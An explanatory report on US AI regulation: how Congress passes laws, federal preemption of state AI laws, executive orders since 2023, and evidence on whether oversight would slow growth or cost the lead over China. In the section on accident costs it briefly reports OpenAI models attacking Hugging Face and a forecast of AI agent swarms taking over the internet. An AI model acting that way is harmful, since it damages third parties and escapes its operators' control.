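# Federal deregulation and state oversight of AI in the United States, and the argument that regulation would slow the economy

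## Who can regulate AI in the United States

Both the federal government and the states can regulate artificial intelligence (AI) in the United States. Since January 2025, President Donald Trump's administration has opposed most AI regulation and tried to stop states from writing their own rules, while several states have passed safety laws for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Congress could resolve this conflict for the whole country but has passed no general AI law. Opponents of oversight argue mainly that rules would slow economic growth or make the country lose its lead over China. How far anyone can act on those arguments depends on long-standing law about how bills pass Congress and what happens when federal and state rules conflict.

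### How a bill becomes federal law

A member of the House of Representatives or the Senate introduces a bill, and it goes to the committee that handles its subject. Committees receive far more bills than they can work on, so the chair chooses which to take up, and most go no further. If a majority of the committee votes to send the bill to the full chamber, the chamber may debate it. Both chambers must agree to identical text before the bill goes to the president, who has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) describes this as the standard route and notes that many bills do not follow it.

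A simple majority can move a bill through the House fairly quickly. In the Senate, a simple majority cannot end debate on most questions, so opponents can use a filibuster to keep a bill from ever reaching a final vote. Ending a filibuster requires a cloture vote of three-fifths of all senators, or 60 of 100, a threshold the Senate has used since 1975 (U.S. Senate, *About Filibusters and Cloture*). Senators no longer have to make long speeches to filibuster. A senator can simply object, and 41 senators can block a bill that the other 59 support, as Mesa (2026) explains in *Chuck Schumer’s Victory Preserves Democrats’ Biggest Obstacle*.

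Budget reconciliation bills, which deal with spending and taxes, can pass the Senate with only 51 votes rather than the 60 usually needed to end debate, but strict rules limit what they can contain. In 2025, supporters of a moratorium, a ban on states making or enforcing AI laws for a set number of years, tried to pass it in a reconciliation bill.

If the president vetoes a bill, Congress can override the veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, which is 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone is present. The Congressional Research Service (2019) counted 2,576 vetoes between 1789 and July 2019, of which Congress overrode 111, or 4.3%. That count includes "pocket" vetoes, which Congress can't override because it has adjourned, so the override rate for other vetoes is somewhat higher. A president can still usually stop a bill, and members of Congress write bills with that in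 mind.

The November 2026 elections gave Democrats 56 Senate seats from January 2027, according to Greene's *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?* (2026). That is four short of the number needed to end a filibuster and 11 short of the number needed to override a veto. Democrats would need 51 votes to change the filibuster rule, because Vice President JD Vance would break a tie for the Republicans. Their leaders can therefore lose only five Democratic senators, and at least four have publicly opposed abolishing the filibuster, according to Independent Voter News' *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (2026). Even if the rule changed, the president could still veto bills until January 2029.

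The Senate rules that explain why Congress has no AI safety law also explain why it has no law overriding state AI laws. Republicans held 53 Senate seats in the Congress elected in 2024, so a bill to displace state rules needed Democratic votes unless it could be included in a budget bill. State laws stay in force when Congress passes nothing, so a deadlock favors those who want to keep them.

### Why states can legislate, and when federal law displaces theirs

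States can pass laws without permission from Congress because they have a general power to govern for public health, safety and welfare, called the police power. Congress has only the powers that the Constitution lists, but one of them, the power to regulate commerce among the states, covers most of the modern economy and would certainly cover the sale of AI models.

When federal and state law conflict, the Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes federal law supreme, and state judges must follow it. The displacement of state law by federal law is called preemption. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023) divides the Supreme Court's cases into express and implied preemption. In express preemption, Congress or a federal agency explicitly states that federal law displaces state law. In implied preemption, judges infer the displacement, either because federal and state rules conflict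 or because Congress has taken a whole field for itself.

The 1978 federal law that deregulated air travel is a plain example of express preemption. It barred states from enacting laws "related to a price, route, or service of an air carrier". The Supreme Court later held that the law stopped a state from enforcing guidelines on how airlines advertised their fares.

The exact verb or preposition in such a clause can decide a case, so the wording of AI bills matters. The Court reads "related to" very broadly. The railroad safety statute lets states regulate until a federal rule is "covering" the same subject, and the Court reads "covering" narrowly. It held that federal speed limits displaced state claims that a train had been going too fast, but that federal rules on crossings did not displace claims about poor warning devices at the same crossing. Other statutes bar state requirements "in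 addition to, or different than" the federal ones. A company can rely on that wording even where it could easily comply with both sets of rules.

Courts find conflict preemption in two situations. The first is when no one could obey both the federal and the state law. In the Supreme Court's example, federal law forbids selling avocados with more than 7% oil and a state forbids selling those with less than 8%, so the state law is preempted. The second is when obeying both is possible but the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. This second ground is less settled. Adkins and colleagues report that Justice Clarence Thomas rejects it on the grounds that judges strike down state laws over purposes Congress never put in the text, and that Justice Neil Gorsuch has joined him in calling for its rejection. Adkins and colleagues still consider this a minority view.

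Field preemption, the broadest kind, bars states from regulating a subject even when their laws agree with federal policy. Federal law requires foreign nationals to register with the federal government, and the Supreme Court has held since 1941 that this leaves no room for state registration schemes. In 2012 it struck down an Arizona provision that made violating the federal requirement a state crime too. But the Court is reluctant to find that federal law occupies a whole field, and it defines such fields narrowly. Although nuclear safety is a federal field, California could still block new nuclear plants until the state had found adequate means of disposing of spent fuel, because its stated concern was economic.

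At present, there is little basis for either kind of implied preemption of state AI laws. Congress has passed no AI safety statute that a state rule could contradict, and federal AI law is far from pervasive enough to fill a field. Courts also sometimes presume that Congress did not mean to displace the states' police powers unless that was its clear purpose. The Supreme Court has applied this presumption inconsistently, and in 2016 it suggested that the presumption does not apply to express preemption clauses. Several appeals courts have followed that suggestion, while one still applies the presumption in areas that states have historically regulated. So if Congress writes a clause preempting state AI laws, the states may not be able to count on courts to read it in their favor.

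Congress may regulate people and companies but may not give orders to state legislatures, so a preemption clause must in effect give private parties a right or place a restriction on them. The airline clause passes this test because the Court reads it as giving airlines a federal right to set their fares without state regulation.

### Ceilings and floors

The kind of preemption Congress chooses determines whether states can set stricter rules than the federal one. Ceiling preemption bars states from requiring more than the federal rule does, while floor preemption makes the federal rule a minimum. For example, if Congress required every frontier developer to report serious safety incidents within 15 days, a state law requiring reports within three days would be preempted under a ceiling but remain in force under a floor. A federal floor would also replace a state law that allowed 30 days.

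Both kinds are common outside AI. The federal hazardous waste statute sets a floor, and one of its provisions lets states impose stricter requirements. A provision like this, which lists the state laws a federal statute leaves in force, is called a savings clause. Ceilings can be harder to spot. In 2000 the Supreme Court rejected a state-law claim that Honda had been negligent in selling a car without a driver's airbag, even though nothing in the federal statute expressly barred the claim. Federal regulators had deliberately given carmakers a choice among restraint systems so that airbags could be phased in, and a state duty to install one would have removed that choice. In 2011 the Court allowed a similar claim over rear seatbelts because regulators did not consider it important to preserve the manufacturers' options in that case.

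Much of the argument over "a national standard" for AI is about whether states could still set stricter rules than the federal ones. A person can want federal AI rules and still oppose a bill that contains them, if those rules are weak and the bill bars states from going further.

### The dormant Commerce Clause

Opponents of state AI laws can also invoke the dormant Commerce Clause, which needs no act of Congress. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate interstate commerce, and under this doctrine, courts have long inferred that states may not burden that commerce too much, even when Congress has passed no law on the subject. The argument looks promising against AI laws because a developer in one state sells the same model in all fifty, so a strict rule in California or New York can set the terms everywhere.

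The main obstacle to challenging state AI laws under the dormant Commerce Clause, the doctrine that limits state interference with interstate commerce, is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). The case concerned California's Proposition 12, which bans the sale in California of whole pork from the offspring of sows kept in pens too small to turn around in. California imports almost all its pork, so most of the cost falls on farmers elsewhere. The producers conceded that the law treated in-state and out-of-state farmers alike, but they asked for an "almost per se" rule against state laws that in practice control commerce outside the state. The Court refused, holding that its older cases were about states protecting their own businesses from outside competitors and that virtually every state law has some effect beyond the state's border. The Congressional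 Research Service's *Supreme Court Narrows Dormant Commerce Clause and Upholds State Animal Welfare Law* (2023) treats the ruling as narrowing the doctrine.

The producers' fallback was a balancing test from *Pike v. Bruce Church*, a 1970 case about an Arizona order that cantaloupes grown in the state be packed there. Under *Pike*, a court may strike down even an evenhanded law if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. Gorsuch, Thomas and Amy Coney Barrett thought that no court could weigh pork costs against moral objections to cruelty. Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan thought courts could, but that the producers had not shown a substantial burden. The other four justices would have let the *Pike* claim proceed. Six justices therefore accepted balancing in principle, and five (Barrett and the last four) thought the producers had plausibly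 alleged a substantial burden. The producers lost because only four justices held both views.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argued in September 2025 that state AI laws are open to challenge under *Pike* because their burdens are heavy and their safety benefits doubtful. In *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, Bullock (2025), who works at the legal research group LawAI, thinks this argument is unlikely to succeed. Whether New York's frontier safety law will make people safer is a policy judgment that the state's legislators have already made, and the *Pike* opinion itself distinguished the cantaloupe order from safety laws, where courts have long accepted local regulation. Bullock acknowledges that a law would probably be unconstitutional if it exempted in-state developers from burdens it put on everyone else.

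Bullock seems right about the likely result, though the votes in *Ross* make it less certain than a quick reading of the majority opinion suggests. A developer with hard evidence of large compliance costs might persuade a court to weigh those costs against the law's benefits. The developer would then have to show that the costs clearly exceed the value of reducing catastrophic risk, and people disagree about how large that risk is.

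### What an executive order can do to a state law

An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies, not a statute, and it cannot by itself preempt a state law. Bullock points out that Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed in December 2025 against state AI laws, does not claim to preempt them, though headlines sometimes implied that it could.

A president can tell officials to use the powers they already have. Federal lawyers can sue a state and ask a judge to find its law unconstitutional or preempted. A valid federal regulation preempts state law, but an agency can write one only if Congress gave it authority over the subject. Agencies can also look for grants to withhold from states whose laws the White House opposes.

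Each of these has a limit. Judges decide the lawsuits, and the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, notes that the Supreme Court has overturned the doctrine that required them to defer to an agency's reading of the statute it administers. It also stresses that the administration cannot alone rewrite funding terms that Congress set. Still, a threat can have an effect even if the courts eventually find it unlawful, because a state legislator weighing an AI bill against a broadband grant may not want to wait several years for a ruling.

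### Federal policy since 2023

Executive orders are easy to undo, and recent federal AI policy consists largely of them. President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Using the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets presidents direct industry for national defence, Biden required companies to tell the Commerce Department when they trained a model using more than 10^26 computational operations. They also had to report how they protected the finished model from theft and the results of their safety tests. The department proposed a rule to put the reports on a regular schedule but had not finished it when Biden left office. The order is no longer in force, but several later laws and bills use the 10^26 threshold to identify frontier models.

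Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which made it federal policy to sustain and enhance American dominance in AI. He told officials to find everything the government had done under the revoked order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of that goal. He also gave them 180 days to write an action plan.

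Vance presented the new position at an international AI summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said, and he warned that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off. He made both of the arguments that opponents of oversight rely on, one about the economy and one about rival powers.

The AI Action Plan followed in July 2025. Most of it concerned data centres, exports and government use of AI, but one passage dealt with the states. The White House wrote that AI-related federal money should not go to states with burdensome AI regulations, and recommended that agencies with discretionary grants consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" when awarding them. It added that the federal government should not interfere with states' right to pass prudent laws that do not unduly restrict innovation.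 The plan does not define "burdensome" or "prudent", and as a statement of policy it had no legal force over the states. But it made the use of grants as leverage official policy five months before the December order.

The plan called for the government to test frontier models for national security dangers and gave much of that work to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. It began under Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025. Its staff make voluntary agreements with developers, help write technical guidelines, test models for abilities such as helping with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, and assess foreign systems. In September 2025 they published a comparison of models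 from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones. CAISI is not a regulator, because no statute gives it the power to license a model, fine a developer or block a release.

As of early December 2026, Congress has passed no general AI safety statute. It has passed narrow laws, such as the Take It Down Act of May 2025, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated images. Members have introduced broader bills, including the FRONTIER Act. Older laws on fraud, consumer protection and discrimination also apply to AI companies, but no federal statute requires a frontier developer to publish a safety framework describing how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. American developers' legal duties of this kind come from state legislatures, California's first among them.

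## Would oversight slow economic growth?

Trump prefers light regulation of AI because he thinks it supercharges the economy, according to Garekar's *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026). When several AI executives asked for more government oversight in September 2026, he wrote that strong regulation would drive their companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy", as ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) reports.

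People who share this view usually make some mix of four claims. Complying with rules costs money, which deters firms from building things. Differing rules in fifty states multiply that cost. AI investment is sustaining US growth, so disrupting it would be too risky. Slower AI progress would drive down share prices and, in turn, household spending. Any of these claims could be true without the others, and the evidence is much better for some than for the rest.

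### What compliance costs do to firms

A large company can spread the cost of lawyers and safety staff over billions of dollars in revenue, while a startup may face a similar bill with very little revenue. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to Trump, made a version of this argument in September 2026. Garekar reports that Sacks accused Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, of "regulatory capture", meaning that Amodei wanted rules that would protect early leaders and hold back newer rivals.

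The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argues in *Sam Altman & Jensen Huang Visit Washington, D.C. at Our AI Moment* that light-touch policy allowed the United States to invest $3 trillion in building the internet between 1995 and 2025 and to lead the world in software and cloud computing. It's hard to conclude much from this history, because we can't know what would have happened under stricter rules. Studies of particular regulations come closer to measuring an effect.

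*The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) studied French firms, which become subject to many labor laws only once they have 50 employees. It found that the share of firms that patent drops sharply just below that size. Firms normally innovate more when demand for their products rises for reasons outside their control, but those just under the threshold responded much less, presumably because growing would bring them under the extra rules. Using a model of the whole economy fitted to these data, the paper estimated that the rules acted like a tax of about 2.5% on profits and reduced total innovation by about 5.4%. Almost all of the loss was in minor improvements, because a firm with a breakthrough expects to grow far beyond 50 employees anyway.

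This is good evidence that regulation can reduce innovation, and state frontier laws have thresholds too. New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. If a developer just above that threshold made a 20% profit, or $100 million, a burden equal to the French one would be $2.5 million a year. A few lawyers and safety researchers could easily cost that much. A company near the threshold might notice the cost, but one with $20 billion in revenue would not, and most companies training the most capable models are well above the threshold.

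*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) found a much larger effect. The study followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. The EU's privacy law, the GDPR, took effect during that period, in May 2018. About a third of the available apps left the store, and the number of new apps fell by half. Some of the apps that never appeared would probably have been popular, since nobody knows in advance which apps will succeed. The economists estimated that in the long run the law reduced both app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third. They did not put a value on the extra privacy. Because the law reached most of the market at once, there was no good comparison group, so the result depends heavily on timing.

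The privacy law applied to one-person developers as well as to Google, and many small apps made almost no money, so it makes sense that those apps left. A law that exempts every company with less than $500 million in revenue can't drive out hobbyists in the same way. The app study gives more reason to worry about state AI laws that cover ordinary businesses, such as rules for software that screens job applicants.

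There are few direct estimates of what state AI rules cost. In 2025, the staff of California's privacy agency estimated that a draft of its rules on automated decisions would cost businesses $834 million in the first year. After the agency narrowed the rules, the estimate fell to $143 million. The state paid for this work, and an agency has some reason to understate the cost of its own rules, just as an industry group has reason to overstate it. But the drop shows how much the cost can depend on which businesses and decisions a rule covers.

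New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is unlikely to bankrupt a developer with $500 million in annual revenue. It amounts to 0.2% of that revenue, and the share is smaller for bigger companies. The fine may well be too small to make a reluctant developer comply. Opponents can fairly reply that fines are only part of the burden, since a developer also has to pay staff to comply, may release models later, and may hand material to people who want to sue it.

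### Differing rules in fifty states

The leading AI companies, smaller startups and the Trump administration have all argued for one federal standard on the grounds that conflicting state laws, which opponents call a patchwork, will hold companies back, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. The strongest version of this argument is that a company has to find out what each state requires before it can know whether it has a problem, and has to keep checking as legislatures amend their laws.

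The cost of complying with many states' laws depends on how much the laws differ. Suppose that complying with one state's law costs a developer $2 million a year. If the other 49 states pass near copies, and each adds $100,000 in legal work and paperwork, the total is $6.9 million. If each state instead requires a separate $2 million program, the total is $100 million. These numbers are hypothetical, but the two sides disagree mainly about the gap between them.

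So far, frontier safety laws look relatively cheap to comply with across several states. Axios reports that these laws have begun to mirror one another, and that the leading labs have become more supportive of what Chris Lehane of OpenAI calls "reverse federalism", in which states lead by passing similar laws. OpenAI and Anthropic supported an Illinois bill of this kind. Companies can also meet many differing requirements at once. If one state wants a report on an accident within three days and another allows 15, a company can report to both within three.

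American technology companies have dealt with differing state laws before. In 2002, California passed the first state law requiring companies to tell people about data breaches, and by 2018 every state had one, with varying deadlines and definitions. Complying with these laws took legal work, but internet companies grew enormously over the same period. The argument that differing state laws slow growth is stronger for laws about hiring, lending or chatbots, where states regulate many more companies and have copied each other less.

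### How much of US growth comes from AI

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of what a country produces. One way to calculate it is to add up household consumption, business investment, government purchases and exports, then subtract imports. If a company buys a $100,000 server made in Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $100,000, so GDP stays the same. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross Domestic Product 2nd Quarter 2025 (Third Estimate)* (2025) calls imports "a subtraction in the calculation of GDP". The subtraction removes foreign production that the investment figure included, and doesn't mean that the import harms the economy. If the company instead spends the $100,000 on American builders, GDP rises by about that amount.

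Growth depends on how much spending changes. A category's contribution to growth is roughly its share of GDP times its growth rate, so a category that makes up 4% of GDP and grows by 25% adds one percentage point. If companies spend a record amount on data centers one year and the same amount the next, that spending adds nothing to growth in the second year.

Harvard economist Jason Furman made the best-known estimate of AI's contribution to growth. He calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software was 4% of GDP in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92% of GDP growth, as Fortune (2025) reported. The economy shrank at an annual rate of 0.6% in the first quarter and grew at 3.8% in the second, an average of 1.6%. By Furman's calculation, the rest of the economy grew at an annual rate of only 0.1%.

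A magazine article from the Richmond Fed, one of the regional banks of the Federal Reserve, later used the 92% figure as the share of growth that came from "AI investments". But Furman's category was broader than AI. It includes medical instruments and photocopiers, as Knightley points out in *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*, and it counts imported equipment in full. Furman had also warned that growth would probably not have been near zero without the boom, since interest rates would have been lower and other sectors could have grown more, according to Hill (2025) in *Data center investment drives US economy growth*.

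Jan Hatzius, the chief economist of Goldman Sachs, later said that AI investment had contributed "basically zero" to US growth in 2025. Gizmodo contrasted this with an estimate by St. Louis Fed economists that it accounted for 39% of growth in the third quarter of that year. Such estimates differ so widely partly because economists make different choices about what counts as AI and how to treat imports.

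*The AI Buildout and the Economy* (2026), by Federal Reserve Board economists Soto, Thieu and Allen, is among the most careful studies. They add up investment in software, data centers, power facilities and computers, then subtract net imports of computers and parts. Because some imported computers go to consumers, they scale the trade figures down by the share of capital goods. They acknowledge that the result is rough. Official statistics have no line for AI, and the power category includes electrical work unrelated to AI.

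In the first quarter of 2026, AI added an estimated 0.73 percentage points to annualized growth of 2.1%, or roughly a third. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports that net computer imports had subtracted 0.45 points. In the last quarter of 2025, the same kinds of AI spending added 0.75 points before imports were subtracted but only 0.14 after.

James Knightley of the bank ING similarly estimates that AI accounted for about a third of US growth in the year to the second quarter of 2026. The broadest measure of technology investment, without subtracting imports, accounted for 50.2% of growth. Counting only computers and software lowered the share to 44%, and subtracting net imports lowered it to 36%. Knightley's estimate is slightly lower still because some of that spending isn't on AI. The consultancy Capital Economics also attributes about a third of US growth over the past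 year to AI.

The economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Investment in computers and related equipment rose at a rate of 37.4% and software at 9.6%, as Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*. Imports also surged. Using revised data, Menzie Chinn calculated in Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) that AI-related imports subtracted about as much from growth as AI-related investment added. The net effect in that quarter may therefore have been close to zero.

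A single quarter's figures can be misleading, though. If imported chips sit in a warehouse before a company installs them, they count first as inventories and later as investment. Inventories did rise in the third quarter, and Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) identifies them as the big difference from the quarter before. "About a third" still seems like the best summary for the past year, but the share varied widely from quarter to quarter.

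Growth would fall by less than a third if the AI boom stopped, because AI also takes workers, parts and money from other industries. Business investment outside technology fell year on year for six straight quarters up to early 2026, according to Knightley. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, describes businesses unable to find construction workers and computer prices rising at a rate of 13.1%. Some of the investment outside technology would come back if AI companies bought less, though probably not right away.

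The growth argument also has a long-run version that doesn't depend on construction. If AI makes workers more productive, any rule that delays it also delays higher incomes. If AI would eventually raise growth by half a percentage point a year, a one-year delay would leave GDP about 0.5% lower than it could have been for as long as the country stayed a year behind, and a one-month delay about 0.04% lower. Soto and colleagues found no clear sign of this productivity boost in national data by July 2026, but they note that such gains have often come years after the investment. This may be the best economic argument against a long pause, but it is a weak argument against requiring developers to publish a document.

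### What the largest companies add to GDP

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend up to about $740 billion on capital projects in 2026, compared with about $410 billion in 2025. Annual US GDP is about $33 trillion, so $740 billion is 2.2% of GDP and the $330 billion increase is 1%. The increase would add less than that to US growth, because some of the money goes abroad and much of the rest buys imported equipment.

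The table is based on the assumptions that the companies spend a fifth of the money outside the United States and that imports offset half of the remainder. The second assumption is close to the Federal Reserve economists' figures, in which net computer imports offset about 55% of the gross contribution from AI investment over the two quarters above.

| | Planned for 2026 | Share of GDP | Increase over 2025 | Share of GDP |
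|---|---|---|---|---|
| All capital spending | $740 billion | 2.2% | $330 billion | 1.0% |
| Spending in the US | $592 billion | 1.8% | $264 billion | 0.8% |
| After imports | $296 billion | 0.9% | $132 billion | 0.4% |

On these assumptions, the four companies add about 0.4% to GDP in 2026. Other companies invest in AI too, so this is consistent with AI contributing about a third of growth in total. The real figure could easily be lower, because part of the extra money pays for higher chip prices rather than more chips, and part goes to land purchases, which add nothing to GDP. Some of the money also has little to do with AI. Soto and colleagues note that servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of Amazon's gross property and equipment at the end of 2025.

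If regulation stopped the entire increase and nothing replaced it, the direct loss would be about 0.4% of GDP. If it stopped a tenth, the loss would be about 0.04%.

### Safety rules and limits on data centers

Rules about models and rules about buildings affect this investment very differently. A frontier safety law typically requires a developer to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. Suppose ten developers each spent $100 million a year on this, which seems high. Their combined $1 billion would be about 0.14% of what the four companies plan to invest in 2026. Much of the $1 billion would pay American lawyers and engineers, so it would not simply disappear from GDP, although those people could have been doing something more useful.

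A ban on new data centers, by contrast, directly stops construction. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated in November 2026 that construction pauses could put at risk about 30% of the US data center capacity expected to open in 2028, according to The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026). Such restrictions mostly come from disputes over electricity, land and noise, and would apply equally to a company with excellent safety practices.

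A mandatory slowdown is one safety policy that could have a large effect on investment. In September 2026, Amodei called for pacing, or slowing frontier development so that safety work can keep up. If models improved more slowly, their developers might need fewer new chips. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, predicted that the big cloud companies would "all stop building data centers" and rely on what they had already built, as Roytburg reports in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (2026). If Luria is right, opponents of a pause have a valid point about investment, but that point doesn't apply to transparency laws, which don't limit how much computing power anyone can buy.

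### What the stock market reacted to

Share prices affect growth because people spend more when they feel richer. Knightley notes that US households' financial assets grew from $109 trillion to $142 trillion in the three and a half years after ChatGPT came out. Knightley assumes that people spend 1.5 cents of each extra dollar of wealth, which implies about $144 billion a year in extra spending, or 0.44% of GDP. This estimate attributes the whole increase to AI, though shares would presumably have risen somewhat without it.

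Chinn estimates a larger risk in Econbrowser's *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (2026). GDP growth would be about two-thirds of a percentage point lower if household wealth stayed flat in 2026 after inflation, which would take a fall of about 7% in the S&P 500 share index between June and December. A crash in AI shares could therefore plausibly do more damage than a modest cut in data center spending, but that is an argument against safety rules only if they would cause a crash.

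The best test so far was on Monday, 14 September 2026, the first trading day after Amodei called for a slowdown. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had publicly agreed with the call. The S&P 500 fell by 0.48% and the Nasdaq Composite by 0.56%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026). Chipmakers fell further, with Nvidia down 3.3%, Advanced Micro Devices down 4%, and the memory makers Micron and Sandisk down about 5%, according to The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026).

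But some of the biggest AI spenders gained. By late morning, Alphabet was up almost 2%, Microsoft 1.6% and Meta about 1.4%, although Amazon, another large spender, fell by about 1.6%. A possible reason for the gains, according to Roytburg, is that a slowdown would let these companies cut their spending while still earning money from the data centers they have, whereas Nvidia depends on that spending for its revenue.

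It's also unclear how much of the day's fall was due to AI. Oil had risen above $105 a barrel, government bond yields were climbing, and traders expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates that week. Luria doubted that the labs would slow down, and if many investors agreed, share prices reflected only a small chance of a slowdown. A law enforcing one might have caused a much larger fall.

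Later falls were bigger, and investors blamed them on other things. On 30 October, the Nasdaq fell by more than 3.5% because investors worried about the enormous cost of AI and whether it would pay off, according to Slashdot's *US Tech Stocks See Sharp Falls As AI Spending Nears $1 Trillion* (2026). On 5 November, the Nasdaq 100 was on track to lose more than $2 trillion in value. Nvidia fell by 9%, Advanced Micro Devices by 15% and CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, by 12%, The Korea Times reports.

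That sell-off came two days after the midterm elections, in which voters rejected data centers in local ballots. *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (Oreskovic, 2026) links the fall to those votes, though investors also worried about financing and about returns on AI spending. This supports the claim that government action can hurt AI shares, but investors feared a limit on construction, so opponents of safety laws can't fairly count the sell-off as evidence about those laws.

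### What accidents could cost

Estimates of the cost of oversight usually assume that nothing would go wrong without it. ABC News reports that Amodei argued in September that swarms of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months, and that without guardrails the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars or more. OpenAI models had already attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. Altman conceded that pacing would have a cost but said it would be "well worth" paying.

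Damage of $300 billion would equal 0.9% of GDP, more than twice what the four companies add to GDP in the example above. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, because GDP counts repairs but doesn't subtract destroyed property. Amodei's forecast is also very uncertain, and his company might benefit if its rivals slowed down. Still, a rule that costs the country $1 billion a year would break even if it reduced the yearly chance of a $300 billion disaster by a third of a percentage point.

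An accident can also hurt an industry by destroying trust in it. After two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, regulators around the world grounded the model, and Boeing stopped making it for several months. Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin said in January 2020 that the problems with this one model could reduce US growth that year by as much as half a percentage point. If a serious accident made hospitals and banks afraid to use AI, it would also delay the productivity gains that opponents of regulation want to protect.

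These arguments support only rules that prevent accidents. A developer could publish a long safety framework and be no safer. So someone who accepts everything Amodei says about the danger could still think a particular state law isn't worth its cost. To judge that, they would need to look at what the law makes companies do.

### The debate inside the White House

Trump said publicly in September that fears of AI are a hoax. Insiders told the New York Times that he privately worries a pause in AI growth could bring down the wider economy. Raw Story's *Trump frantically papers over disputes in his White House* (2026), which summarizes the Times report of 18 September, says that Sacks has been especially influential in shaping this view. Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg have told Trump that losing ground to China matters more than safeguards at home. Both run companies with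 a great deal of money in AI, though someone with a financial stake can still be right about the risk to markets.

After a series of AI failures over the summer, some administration officials who had once championed unregulated growth quietly admitted that cyberattacks, biological misuse and interference with military systems no longer seemed far-fetched. Any of these could also destabilize the economy, so concern about growth doesn't necessarily favor leaving AI unregulated.

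Trump's cabinet was also split, according to reporting by The Atlantic summarized in Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted the government to stay out of the way. White House chief of staff Susie Wiles seemed open to regulation, as did Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whose department would have to help deal with any financial crisis.

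## Would oversight cost the United States its lead over China?

In June 2026, Sacks estimated that the United States was six to nine months ahead of China in AI and warned that overregulation could cost it that lead, according to Moriarty's *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* (2026). This warning holds only if the lead is small and matters a great deal, oversight slows American companies, and China continues at full speed. If the lead were several years, the United States could slow down somewhat and still be ahead, and if both countries slowed equally, the lead would stay the same.

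### How large the lead is

Sacks gave a lower estimate in June 2025, a year earlier, when he still worked in the White House. He said China was perhaps three to six months behind, as Alper reported in *China is only 3-6 months behind US in AI, Trump official says* (2025). The White House explained that he meant AI models and that Chinese chips were one to two years behind, according to TrendForce's *China Just 3-6 Months Behind US in AI Models*. By Sacks's estimates, the lead grew during a year in which California's frontier safety law took effect. Two rough guesses can't show that the law did no harm, but nothing in them suggests that it was eroding the lead.

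The research group Epoch AI reached a similar figure by comparing benchmark scores. In early 2026 it estimated that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The estimate covers only released models, and American labs have stronger ones that they haven't released. The gap also varies by type of model. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) calls Seedance, made by the Chinese company ByteDance, the best video generator in the world.

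The gap in computing power is much wider. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images to estimate that Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centers, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates the site's capacity as equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which implies about 1.2 million for Colossus 2. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach the equivalent of 141,000 in early 2028, or about 12% of Colossus 2's current capacity.

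Comparing two sites could mislead, since a country can spread its chips over many buildings, but the gap in chip production is also large. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would be about 11% of Nvidia's.

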